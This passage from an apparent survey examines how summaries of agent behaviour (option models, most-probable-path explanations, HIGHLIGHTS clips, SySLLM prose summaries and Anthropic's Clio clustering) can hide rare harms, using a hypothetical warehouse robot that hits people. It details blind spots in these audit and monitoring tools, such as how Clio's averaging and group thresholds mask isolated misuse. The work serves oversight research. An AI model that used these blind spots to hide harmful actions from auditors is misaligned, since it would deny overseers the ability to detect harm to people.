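Graphs, rules and trees describe what an agent does at each step, however coarsely they group its states. A list of skills merges steps instead, so "fetch a pallet" replaces several dozen turns and movements.

### What an option is

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced options as a formal version of skills. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, still describes the framework as widely adopted. An option has three parts:

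- an initiation set, which lists the states where the agent may start the option;
- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

For example, a robot may start a docking option only when its battery charger is in sight. The option's policy steers the robot towards the charger, and the option stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of it. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, and two options in a row make a longer option. A summary that describes behaviour as a sequence of options is coarser when the options are longer.

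To plan with an option o, the agent needs a model of its results. For each state s where the option may start, the model has two parts:

r(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k]

p(s′ | s, o) = Σ γ^k · P(the option stops in s′ after k steps)

Here k is the number of steps the option lasts, and the sum runs over all possible values of k. The first part is the expected discounted reward while the option runs. The second is a distribution over end states, with less weight on endings that take longer to reach.

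Planning with options saves a lot of computation. Sutton and colleagues use a grid of four rooms, with two options in each room, one leading to each doorway. When the goal was a doorway and the agent planned with single moves, accurate values spread by only one cell per round of calculation. With the doorway options, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. If the models of the options are correct, following a plan made from them also earns the predicted average reward, which planning with merged states can't generally guarantee.

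### What the model leaves out

Suppose a robot normally earns a reward of 10 for "fetch a pallet" and always ends at the packing station. On 1 run in 1,000, it hits someone on the way, which reduces its reward by 50, and then continues to the station. Ignoring discounting, the expected reward falls by 50/1,000 = 0.05, from 10 to 9.95, and the end states don't change.

A harmless delay that reduces the reward by 1 point on every twentieth run would produce exactly the same model. If the robot fetches 100 pallets a day, though, it hits someone about once every ten days. If the reward doesn't include collisions, the model doesn't even show the 0.05 reduction in average reward. The model doesn't record actions, so it is the same whether the robot accelerated at the person (version A) or just kept driving (version B).

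*Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) uses a model with a third part, the option's expected duration. A collision that delays the robot would increase this duration, but only slightly if such collisions are rare. A 20-step delay on 1 run in 1,000 adds 0.02 steps to the average.

The collision disappears because the model keeps only averages. A log of the total reward from each of 3,000 runs would have a 95% chance of including a collision, which would stand out as a total of −40 among totals of 10. Using options doesn't prevent an auditor from having these totals. Sutton and colleagues stress that an option is an ordinary policy that anyone can examine step by step, whereas earlier theory treated such skills as indivisible units.

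### Recording what happens inside a skill

Yao, Szepesvári and colleagues, in *Universal Option Models*, replace the expected reward with an expected count of visits to each state:

u(s, s′) = E[Σ γ^t · 1(the agent is in s′ at step t)]

Each state's count is summed over every step until the option stops. Multiplying each count by the reward the agent expects in that state and adding the results gives the option's expected reward. The counts don't depend on the reward, so they remain valid if it changes. In one experiment, four units in a strategy game moved in the same way but earned different rewards in enemy territory, and a single set of counts served all four.

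An auditor could use the same property to measure harm. If each collision state has a harm score of 1 and every other state has a score of 0, the expected harm score of "fetch a pallet" is about 0.001, or one collision per 1,000 runs. This works for version B even if the robot's own reward ignores collisions, as long as the state records that a collision has happened.

The drawback is length. The game map had 11 × 11 cells, so for every starting cell, each option needs 121 counts instead of the usual model's one expected reward. That is too many to read, so the report would have to show only the states the auditor has marked as dangerous. For larger problems, Yao and colleagues count features instead of states, which is shorter but can't identify a hazard that no feature describes.

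A much shorter remedy is to print the worst event recorded during each skill, such as "fetch a pallet: average 9.95, worst step −50". This adds one entry per skill, and its value doesn't shrink when the event is rare. But it only covers harms that the reward includes, and an accident with a larger penalty can displace a more important one. If dropping a pallet has a reward of −60, the entry shows the dropped pallet instead of the injured person. Separate entries for each kind of harm would prevent this, but ten skills and five kinds of harm would require 50 entries.

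### The most probable path for a team of robots

With several agents, even a list of skills can become long, because the summary has to show who does what and in which order. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reduce a team's policy to one sequence of completed tasks. In their main example, a drone and two ground robots have to rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and put out a fire. The rescue takes the drone and a ground robot, and the obstacle takes both ground robots. The method works as follows:

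1. The user chooses some yes-or-no features. Here they record whether each robot has detected or completed each task.
2. The trained team runs, and the method counts how often it moves from one combination of features to another. These frequencies become transition probabilities, averaged over the merged states as in Topin and Veloso's graphs.
3. Each transition gets a length equal to −log of its probability. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths, then finds the shortest path from the start to a state where every task is complete.
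4. The method follows this path and prints each completed task with the robots that completed it.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest path is also the most probable one. In the example, the drone and a ground robot rescue the victim, the two ground robots remove the obstacle, and the drone puts out the fire. Most of the compression comes from choosing a single path:

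| What the summary could print | 3 rescue robots | 5 rescue robots | 19 warehouse robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps where a task is completed | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| States on the most probable path | 8 | 24 | 15 |
| All abstract states | 63 | 839 | 114 |
| All transitions | 577 | 4,985 | 1,500 |

### What "sound" means here

Boggess and colleagues call their abstract model sound because every transition in it matches at least one decision they recorded. They call the printed summary sound because it comes from a path through that model, so it contains no invented steps. A summary that is sound in this sense can still leave out almost everything the team does. In formal verification, a sound analysis usually offers the opposite guarantee, that it misses no violations.

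A path can be sound even if no run has followed it. Suppose robots with full batteries go from the dock through a junction to the far aisles, while robots with low batteries go from the near aisles through the same junction to the charger. If no feature records the battery level, the model contains a path from the dock through the junction to the charger, which no robot takes even though every transition on it is real.

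### How many runs the path describes

If the most likely branch has a probability of 0.9 at each of five steps, the most probable path matches 0.9^5 = 59% of runs, and the other 41% depart from it somewhere. At the same probability, a path of 8 states (7 transitions) would match 48% of runs, and one of 24 states (23 transitions) only 9%. To cover 95% of runs, the 24-state path would need a probability of about 99.8% at every transition. The paper doesn't give the probabilities of its paths, so a reader can't tell how typical they are.

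The printed task order may cover more runs than the most probable path, because several paths can complete the tasks in the same order. For the same reason, the most probable path may not show the most common order. If one path with a probability of 0.3 starts with the rescue, and ten paths with a probability of 0.07 each start with the fire, the summary would show the rescue first, although the team starts with the fire in 70% of runs. Adding up the probabilities of all paths with the same task order would correct this without making the summary longer.

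The summary omits failures by design, because the path has to end with every task complete. If the team fails in 80% of runs, the summary shows how it succeeds in the others. The path also never returns to a state it has already visited, since a loop can only lower the path's probability, so the summary would never show robots that keep undoing each other's work.

The encounter with a person, at 1 step in 10,000, would be on a side branch for both versions of the warehouse robot. The abstract model might still contain that branch, in which case only the final report omits the behavior. The summary can also omit frequent harm, because it lists only completed tasks. A team could knock over a shelf on the way to every rescue, and the summary would show only the rescues.

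Printing all the states on the path would put the shelf back in the summary if a feature recorded it, and would lengthen the summary from 3 entries to 8 in the three-robot example. There is some evidence that people find such detail useful. In *SHRIMP* (2026), participants gave a robot household tasks such as setting a table. They rated the system as significantly more transparent when they could see and edit the robot's basic steps than when they saw no plan. One participant said the steps showed where the system had interpreted a task differently. However, these ratings and comments don't measure how many errors people caught. Neither a list of planned steps nor a more detailed version of the most probable path would include a 1-in-1,000 accident.

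### What the user study measured

Boggess and colleagues tested their summaries on 116 people, who answered two questions using charts of completed tasks and two using animations of the most probable path. They averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 2 with the charts and 0.9 with the animations, so the charts presented this information better. But both formats showed only the most probable path, so neither could have helped anyone find behavior off that path.

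One sample question asked which robots are required to remove an obstacle, but a single path shows only which robots did remove it. Participants also rated the charts significantly higher for completeness, but not for any of the other six qualities. The questionnaire called an explanation complete if it gave all the information needed to answer the questions, and an auditor would need much more information than that.

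The same paper also presents a method for answering users' questions about the policy, and its more readable answers can hide rare actions. When a user asks what the drone does after detecting the victim, an older method lists everything it might do: rescue the victim, move or wait. The new method gives only the most likely relevant action, which is to rescue the victim. Across three types of question, participants got 5.2 out of 6 right with the new method and 2.3 with the old one, but only the old method would list an action that the agent had taken once.

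Other questions would suit an auditor better. The answer to "When does the robot accelerate?" covers every recorded state where it accelerated, however rare, so a single encounter could expose version A. "What does the robot do when a person is in the aisle?" could expose either version, because the answer uses only states with a person in them. But the auditor has to think of the question, and a feature has to record whether a person is present. The new method also considers only actions the user has marked as relevant. If the user marked only stopping as relevant to people, the answer could never be "accelerates".

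### Showing more than one sequence

In a follow-up, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng study teams where each robot makes its own decisions. They draw a diagram of each episode, showing which robots completed each task and which tasks came before others. They prove that the diagram includes every robot's full task sequence, but only for that one episode. To show what the team may do in future, they suggest simulating many episodes and reporting a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one.

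In the largest rescue setting, with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so the "most frequent" diagram would describe only one episode. Each diagram has 8 nodes, while graphs of all the sequences in those episodes have 534 nodes.

In the user study, participants who saw the three most frequent plans, with the share of episodes that followed each, answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 for side-by-side graphs of the individual robots. Printing the shares is an easy improvement because readers can see how much is missing. Plans with shares of 40%, 20% and 10% leave 30% of episodes unexplained, and in the nine-robot setting three plans would leave 97%. The study's questions covered which robots can do a task, which are most likely to do it, and in what order the tasks happen, but none required participants to find a harmful behavior.

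The side-by-side graphs also highlighted each robot's most likely sequence separately, which the paper warns can mislead. Suppose that in 40% of runs, robot 1 fights the fire while robot 2 rescues the victim. In the other 60%, robot 2 fights the fire, and robot 1 is equally likely to clear the stairs or remove an obstacle. Fighting the fire is the most likely task for each robot, so the graphs would show both fighting the fire, although they never do so together.

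The follow-up also changes the answers to questions about what happens next. They now list every task that came after the one in question in any episode, which makes them longer. In the largest warehouse setting, with 19 tasks, one answer listed 9 tasks as certain to follow and 11 as possible. An answer about when robots do a task had 153 conditions, all marked "may". "Certain" means only that the order was clear in at least one episode, so a task that followed once in 100 episodes can appear under "will be completed next".

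### The most probable way to fail

The shortest-path method can also search for failures. *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) uses the same −log lengths to find the most probable path to a bad state. Adding this path to Boggess and colleagues' summary would show the most likely route to a collision, even if it is improbable, and would only double the number of sequences. This would require a feature that marks collisions and a log that contains at least one collision.

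A single path usually accounts for only a small part of the risk. If the robots collide in 1 run in 1,000, and the collisions are split evenly among 50 paths, each path has a probability of 1 in 50,000. The summary should therefore print the total probability of a collision next to the path.

Listing all the paths quickly becomes impractical. Han and colleagues add paths in order of probability until their total probability exceeds a set limit. This took 689 paths in a tiny example with one loop, and millions in a protocol that computers use to elect a leader. They warn that users would find such lists incomprehensible, and instead propose regular expressions, a notation in which a star means "repeat any number of times". The 689 paths differ only in how often they go around the loop, so a single expression covers them all.

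## Showing selected episodes

A recorded clip keeps every state and action in order and merges none of them, so an auditor who watches the robot drive at a person doesn't have to decode a node or a rule. A summary made of clips is coarse only because it contains so few of them, and the auditor sees a rare behavior only if the selection rule picks a clip that shows it.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

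The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm of Amir and Amir gives every state an importance score:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are taken over the actions available in the state. A high score means that, by the agent's own estimates, the wrong action there would lose a lot of reward. In the experiments, an agent played 50 games of Pac-Man, and the algorithm kept five clips of 40 steps each. Once the summary has five clips, the algorithm adds a new state only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring state in the summary, whose clip it then replaces. Each clip continues for ten steps after the important state, and the rest shows what led up to it.

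Suppose the warehouse robot makes 50 runs of 1,000 steps. If steps are independent, there is a 99.3% chance that a person is in its aisle at least once. Five clips chosen at random cover 200 steps, so they have about a 2% chance of showing a person there. HIGHLIGHTS scores all 50,000 steps, and the score doesn't depend on how often a state occurs. If the gap in Q-values is 1 on an ordinary step and 100 when a person is present, one encounter is enough to put the person in the summary. Topin and Veloso's importance score, by contrast, shrinks as a feature becomes rarer.

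The procedure can still miss the encounter. After adding a clip, HIGHLIGHTS skips roughly the next 50 steps so that clips don't overlap. If it adds a clip of the robot squeezing past a shelf, and the robot meets a person 30 steps later, the algorithm skips that meeting, and the shelf clip ends 20 steps too early to show it. A higher-scoring clip may later replace the shelf clip, leaving neither event in the summary. Scoring the whole log before choosing clips would avoid this, and Amir and Amir note that the algorithm can easily be adapted to work offline.

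The clips can also leave out the person when common events have larger gaps. If the robot risks falling off the loading dock several times a day, and each of those states has a gap of 120, all five clips may show the dock.

Amir and Amir designed a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, to prevent this kind of repetition. It compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that state's clip only if the new state has a higher score. A person in an aisle would probably resemble an ordinary aisle more than the loading dock. If the summary still has an aisle clip with a gap of 1, the clip of the person replaces it, whatever the scores of the dock clips. But if the most similar clip is one of the dock clips, the summary leaves the person out. Whether the summary shows the person therefore depends on how the auditor measures similarity.

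### What viewers learned from the clips

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play for them, with a bonus for picking the better one.

In the first experiment, 40 people saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, clips chosen at random, and the first clips from the agent's play. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the first clips. If 60% of choices were correct with random clips, odds 2.4 times as high would mean 78% were correct with HIGHLIGHTS. The first clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early in the game.

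A second experiment with 48 people added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The two weakest agents were the hardest pair to tell apart, and participants' odds of choosing correctly between them were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version. Some participants explained their choice by saying they had seen the weakest agent get caught by a ghost.

People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS improved accuracy over random clips most clearly when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent, yet people were no more confident in those choices. Amir and Amir suggest that people who watch a short summary may think it sufficient because they don't know what it left out. They also recommend telling viewers how likely each state is, since a clip of a collision looks the same whether collisions happen daily or once a year.

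These experiments show that selected clips help people judge overall skill. The three agents differed in average score, and nobody had to find a rare fault in an agent that otherwise played well.

### When the Q-values register no danger

If version B's robot never learned that driving on does harm, the gap between its Q-values during the encounter may be the same as in an empty aisle. HIGHLIGHTS would then have no basis for selecting the encounter, even if the log contains hundreds like it. Amir and Amir acknowledge that low-quality agents might not recognize the states that people consider important, and suggest combining the importance scores of several agents.

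An experiment in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) closely matches version B. The researchers trained a simulated car among careful pedestrians, who crossed at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then used a generative model, trained to produce realistic scenes from the simulator, to search for states where even the car's best action had a low value. The resulting pictures contained other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none showed the car about to hit someone. When the researchers moved the car to a version of the simulator where pedestrians crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

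The pictures showed no one stepping in front of the car, but this was only a weak clue. The generative model had learned from the car's own driving, where people rarely did so, and may have been unable to produce such a scene. The second simulator settled the question.

People don't reliably notice what a summary lacks. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing users the states an agent treats as critical, so that they can object if an important one is missing. A state is critical if the best action's Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold. In a test with 72 people using the game Pong, some participants saw a set of critical states with no examples of the ball approaching from above, which implied that the agent would probably miss such balls. They trusted the agent about as much as people who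 saw a complete set. Participants who saw the paddle make a wrong move trusted it much less. Each group had only about 12 people, so the study could easily have been too small to detect a modest effect of the missing states, but seeing an error clearly had more influence.

Huang and colleagues also tested critical states from two trained driving agents on 60 people. One agent crashed about once in 700 steps and the other once in 640. Participants who saw ten critical states from each agent were more inclined to take control from the worse one, while those who saw random states or a one-minute recording showed no such difference. This is good evidence that selected states help people calibrate their trust, although both agents failed far more often than the warehouse robot does.

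A newer score is even less suitable for finding failures. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) multiply the Q-value gap by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, then rank whole episodes by their average score. In a moon-landing task, the five episodes ranked highest by this score earned an average reward of 207, compared with 117 for the five ranked highest by the Q-value gap alone. This suits their purpose of explaining why the agent's best route is better than the alternatives, but an auditor would want the opposite ranking. Averaging also makes a brief danger harder to detect, because one step with a gap of 100 in an episode of 1,000 steps raises the average gap only from 1 to 1.1.

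An auditor can sometimes get a better score from the same agent. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes agents that learn a separate Q-value for each part of the reward, such as speed or lane changes. In its user studies, showing these values helped people identify an agent's priorities more than HIGHLIGHTS did. If the warehouse robot had a separate Q-value for collisions, the auditor could rank states by the gap in that value alone, and scenes at the loading dock would no longer displace scenes with the person. This won't help if the reward omits collisions or the robot never learned about them.

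All these methods draw on situations from the agent's training or its log, which may not include people. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) therefore trains a second policy to move the agent from familiar situations to unusual but reachable ones, and users watch what the agent does from there. For version B, such a clip could show the robot driving at a person, provided the second policy brings the robot to one and someone selects that clip.

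### Choosing examples for a particular reader

HIGHLIGHTS selects the moments that matter to the agent. Lage and colleagues instead chose the examples that would best help a reader predict the rest of the policy. They used the two simulated readers described earlier, one that copies the agent's action in similar states and one that infers the agent's goal. For the study with people, they picked one summary built for each simulated reader in each of two tasks, a 9×9 grid world and the HIV simulator. They then tested people and simulated readers on the same nine questions per task.

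| Task | Summary built for a reader who | Simulated reader who copies | Simulated reader who infers a goal | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Copies similar states | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | Infers a goal | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid world | Copies similar states | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid world | Infers a goal | 11% | 100% | 37% |

The wrong summary halved the copying reader's score on the HIV questions and cut it from 78% to 11% in the grid world. These gaps may be larger than usual, because the researchers chose summaries and questions for which matching the summary to the reader helped. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found in simulations that some summaries for Pac-Man and HIV treatment worked fairly well for both readers, but none did in the grid world.

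People did better than guessing (25% for HIV treatment and 20% in the grid world), but they got fewer than half the answers right whichever summary they saw. For HIV treatment, 78% of participants said they had looked for similar cases, and the summary built for that approach helped them significantly. In the grid world, 27% described inferring a goal and 15% described copying, while the other answers were too vague to classify. Those who inferred a goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who copied. Some participants decided that the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to the tiles' colors.

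Whether a summary includes rare behavior also depends on how correct predictions are counted. In the grid world and Pac-Man, Lage and colleagues counted each distinct state once, however often the agent visits it. Suppose a warehouse has ten aisles of ten cells, and a state records the robot's cell and the cell of a person, if there is one. For each position of the robot, there are 100 possible states, one with no person and 99 with a person in another cell. In nine of them, the person is in the robot's aisle. These situations make up 9% of distinct states but only 0.01% of steps, so including them can raise a summary's score much more when distinct states are counted than when steps are.

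Choosing examples for a particular simulated reader could expose version B. A reader that copies ordinary driving already predicts that the robot will drive forward at the person, so an example of it adds nothing. A reader that assumes robots avoid people would wrongly predict a stop, and an algorithm that picks examples to correct the reader's errors could then show that state. The goal-inferring reader in the study did not make this assumption, so an auditor would have to add it.

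### Comparing two agents

A second agent can provide the expectation that a summary of one agent lacks. Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS method, which they introduced in *I Don't Think So*, looks for states where two agents would act differently. It works as follows:

1. Run one agent, the leader, and at each step ask what the other agent would do.
2. When the two choose different actions, let the other agent take over for a few steps and record where it ends up. Then return to the point of disagreement and continue with the leader.
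3. Score each disagreement by how much the two resulting states differ in value. The value of a state is the sum of both agents' estimates, after rescaling each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1.
4. Swap the agents' roles and repeat, since each leader visits different states.

The summary shows the five highest-scoring disagreements, with both agents on screen at once.

Amitai and Amir tested this on 74 people using three agents that played Frogger, a game where a frog has to cross a road and a river. The agents averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. For each pair of agents, people who watched clips of the two disagreeing about what to do were significantly better at picking the stronger agent than people who watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each. One HIGHLIGHTS clip showed the best agent hopping back and forth between logs, which participants took for indecision.

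In a second study, 45 people watched pairs of highway drivers and judged which one showed more of a given trait. Disagreements summaries gave significantly better results than HIGHLIGHTS summaries for one of the two pairs, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one driver happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, there was no significant difference between the methods.

Suppose an auditor compares version B with a trusted robot that stops for people. The two disagree as soon as a person appears, even though driving forward is version B's usual action and its Q-values don't indicate danger. Version A also disagrees with the trusted robot at that point. The auditor needs only one encounter and no list of hazards, because the trusted robot's behavior is the standard.

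The published score could still leave the disagreement out of the summary. Suppose the trusted robot values stopping at 0.9 and hitting the person at 0.1, while version A has learned the reverse. The two robots' values for each outcome then add up to 1.0, so the disagreement scores zero. The score is highest when both agents agree about which outcome is better, so it suits comparisons of skill. An auditor who worries that an agent has learned to value the wrong things should use only the trusted agent's estimates, which would give this disagreement a score of 0.8.

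A comparison also fails if the trusted agent has the same fault. Two robots trained in the same simulator, with no people in it, may both drive on and never disagree. If the trusted agent has a very different style, the two may disagree at almost every step, and harmless differences can fill the five clips. The most useful reference is therefore an agent that acts much like the audited one but learned about the danger separately. The simulations must also include a person in the aisle. Amitai and Amir ran ten simulations with each agent as leader. If each lasted 1,000 steps, the 20,000 steps would have an 86% chance of including a person.

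### Noticing that an update made things worse

It often makes sense to compare an agent with its own previous version. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied whether people can tell when an update has made an agent worse. Participants watched an agent collect colored balls in a grid with lava, and corrected its actions. The system then offered to replace the agent's policy with the one from a pre-trained set that best matched the corrections. This happened five times, and the instructions warned that updates could make the agent worse.

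The analysis covered 280 people in four groups. One group got each update automatically, with no demonstration. The other three saw the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One of these groups saw the policies on the board where they had given corrections, another on a random board, and the third on a board where the two policies' scores differed most.

Solomon and colleagues counted a choice as correct if it picked the policy with the higher average score over 18 boards. When the update had not improved the agent, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the original board chose correctly 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most of these updates. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, but people who saw the original board gave higher ratings for how well the demonstrations showed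 the effect of their feedback.

In the group that got updates automatically, 65% of the updates improved the average score, so it is understandable that people might accept an update by default. A demonstration on a familiar board can reinforce that habit, because the update may work well where the person corrected the agent but badly elsewhere.

The study measured average performance, so it would have counted some dangerous updates as improvements. Suppose an update raises the warehouse robot's reward from 1 to 1.05 per step but makes it hit a person on 1 step in 10,000, with a penalty of 100 each time. The average reward still rises to about 1.04, so the study would have marked someone wrong for rejecting the update after seeing the collision. The rule that picked the board would still work well here. On a 70-step board without people, the new robot scores 3.5 points more than the old one.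 On a board where it hits someone, it scores nearly 100 points less, so the rule would show the auditor such a board if the pool contains one and the score includes the collision penalty.

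## Written summaries of agent logs by language models

People who watch a handful of clips have to work out the general pattern themselves. A language model can read a much longer log and describe the pattern in prose. To reduce thousands of steps to a page, it has to leave out almost everything, and it is usually instructed to keep what happens often.

### How SySLLM turns a log into a page

*From Actions to Words* presents SySLLM, a system that summarizes a reinforcement learning agent in four steps:

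1. Run the agent and caption every step. In the experiments, hand-written rules turned each observation and action into words, such as what was in front of the agent and whether it turned or moved forward.
2. Store the captions in order, with the reward and an episode number.
3. If the log is too long for the language model to read at once, split it into pieces, summarize each piece, and then summarize the summaries. Repeat until the text fits.
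4. At every summarizing step, have the language model write several candidates and keep one. To choose it, convert each candidate to an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Average the embeddings, rank the candidates by their distance from the average, and take the one in the middle of the ranking.

In *SySLLM*, an earlier version of the paper, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) generated ten candidate summaries and kept the fifth closest to the average as a compromise. They explain that candidates near the average tend to make general statements, while distant ones include details of particular situations.

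SySLLM has a clear advantage over HIGHLIGHTS because it doesn't rely on the agent's Q-values. A language model trained on ordinary text may recognize that driving at a person is dangerous even if the warehouse robot's reward doesn't penalize it, so version B might appear in the summary. But the captions have to mention the person, and a rule-based captioner will do that only if someone wrote a rule for it.

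### Where a rare event drops out

The logs in the experiments were short. The log for one agent, which had to find a key and unlock a door, contained 50 episodes of about 20 steps each, or roughly 1,000 steps in total. A log of that length has about a 10% chance of including something that happens on 1 step in 10,000.

Even if the log includes the robot's encounter with a person, the paper's design goals discourage including it in the summary. The goals are for summaries to capture recurring patterns instead of isolated actions, to be concise, and to reflect how the agent's behavior is distributed. A summary that leaves out a single encounter in 1,000 steps meets all three goals, so the omission would not be an error by the language model.

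The choice between candidates can remove an encounter that the language model noticed. If each of ten candidates has a 30% chance of mentioning the encounter, there is a 97% chance that at least one does. But SySLLM keeps only one candidate, so the mention has about a 30% chance of surviving, assuming it doesn't affect the ranking. It may well affect the ranking if only one candidate mentions the person, because the extra sentence probably moves that candidate away from the average and out of the middle position.

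Each further level of summary can leave out an encounter. If an encounter has a 30% chance of being kept at each level, it has a 9% chance of reaching the final summary with two levels and a 2.7% chance with three. Splitting a long log helps, because one encounter in 100,000 steps is easier to notice in a piece of 1,000 steps. That benefit is lost if the model is again asked, at the next level, for what the pieces have in common.

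An auditor could avoid much of this without a longer summary. They could read all ten candidates, or at least the ones farthest from the average, since those contain the specific details. They could also ask for two outputs from each piece, a description of the usual behavior and a list of dangerous incidents, and pass the list upwards unchanged. SySLLM already stores episode numbers, so each incident could come with a reference to the log.

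The references matter because language models sometimes invent events. If the model reports a collision that never happened in 1 episode in 1,000, and real collisions happen in 1 episode in 10,000, about ten of every eleven collisions on the list will be false. A designer who wants a reliable prose summary therefore has a good reason to exclude anything that appears only once, but an auditor who can look up each incident doesn't need to exclude these events.

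### What the expert scores measure

To test whether SySLLM's summaries were accurate, the researchers recruited six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning. Three students assessed each of eight agents by watching a two-minute video of it and writing their own summary, following the same guidelines as the language model. The researchers then broke all the summaries into single claims and compared them, giving half a point for a partial match.

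Recall, the share of an expert's claims that also appear in SySLLM's summary, averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.69 to 0.93 across agents. Precision, the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts support, also averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. All three experts rejected SySLLM's claim that one agent frequently checks for walls, which suggests that the language model hallucinated it.

These are good scores for a description of typical behavior. But recall can't measure rare behavior, because it covers only what the experts wrote down. If a video shows five steps per second, two minutes of it contain 600 steps and have about a 6% chance of including an event that occurs once in 10,000 steps. If no expert saw the event, leaving it out doesn't lower SySLLM's recall. If one of the three experts saw it and listed it among ten claims, leaving it out lowers the average recall by only about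 0.03.

Precision could fall when a summary correctly reports a rare event. Suppose the experts support all ten claims in a summary. Adding an eleventh claim about a real collision that none of them saw would lower precision from 1 to 0.91, as much as a made-up claim would.

A summary can omit failures even when they aren't rare. The door-unlocking agent failed in 7% of test episodes, so if the logged runs were typical, 50 episodes had a 97% chance of including at least one failure. The main points the paper prints from this agent's summary describe how efficiently the agent finds the key and finishes, with near-maximal rewards, but don't mention any failures.

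### Preferred, but no more accurate

The paper also compares SySLLM's written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV's video summaries in a study of 192 people. Participants watched a two-minute video of an agent, then rated both kinds of summary. The written summaries scored higher on all eight measures of quality, and 75.5% of participants preferred them.

Participants then saw either texts or highlight videos for three agents, and tried to match each one to the right agent among three short clips. One agent headed efficiently for its goal, one could see only nearby cells, and one acted at random. People did better than guessing with both formats. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats for any agent, but people who read the text were significantly more confident about the agent with limited sight.

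Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. One said it gave the reason for turns that looked random in the video. But the language model had seen only captions of the agent's actions, so any reason it gave was an inference. A fluent explanation of ordinary turns may make an auditor less likely to look for what the text omits, though the study didn't test this.

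### Clio: grouping conversations by topic

Companies that run AI assistants have far more text than 50 episodes. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to find patterns in millions of conversations with its Claude models. A language model writes a one- or two-sentence summary of each conversation. The system then converts the summaries to embeddings and groups them with k-means, a standard clustering method that divides them into a chosen number of groups, k, and tries to minimize the total squared distance between each embedding and the center of its group. A language model then names the groups and sorts them into broader ones.

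In one example, Clio sorts 100,000 conversations into 1,000 base groups of about 100 each, with 100 groups above those and 10 at the top. Tamkin and colleagues adjust the number of base groups, k, to the size of the dataset. They don't publish the values because, they explain, k could help someone estimate how much coordinated misuse would be too little to form a separate group.

K-means minimizes the total squared distance from embeddings to their group centers. With a fixed number of groups, it can lower that total more by making a slight distinction within a common topic than by separating the strangest conversation in the dataset. If every embedding has length 1, as is common, the squared distance from an embedding to a center can't exceed 4, so giving one odd conversation its own group lowers the total by at most 4. Dividing a group of 1,000 conversations lowers it by 5 if the average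 squared distance falls by just 0.005.

A group's name can also hide an unusual conversation. Clio names each group from a random sample of 50 of its summaries, plus 50 summaries from just outside the group for contrast. A single unusual conversation has a 50% chance of being sampled in a group of 100, and a 5% chance in a group of 1,000. Even if it is sampled, the name is supposed to reflect most of the summaries rather than one or two.

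Clio can also miss harmful actions because of what it compares. One of its standard questions is what the user asked the assistant to do. If the assistant does something harmful in response to an ordinary request, the answer describes only the request, and Clio groups the conversation with thousands of others like it. This resembles version A with the action left out of the description. Clio can ask other questions, such as how concerning the conversation is on a scale of 1 to 5, but it shows the average for each group, which hides a single extreme case just as the failure probability in CAPS does. Tamkin and colleagues' chart of concern scores omits groups averaging below 1.75 for readability, so a group whose other conversations were all rated 1 would need almost 19% rated 5 to appear.

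To protect privacy, Clio also normally discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum. A behavior found in 1 of every 10,000 conversations would appear ten times in a sample of 100,000, so a 50-chat minimum would remove it even if it had formed its own group. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum, and authorized staff can trace a group back to its original conversations.

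Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. It is better at finding harm that no single conversation reveals. In one case, many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but the size of the group led staff to a coordinated spam operation.

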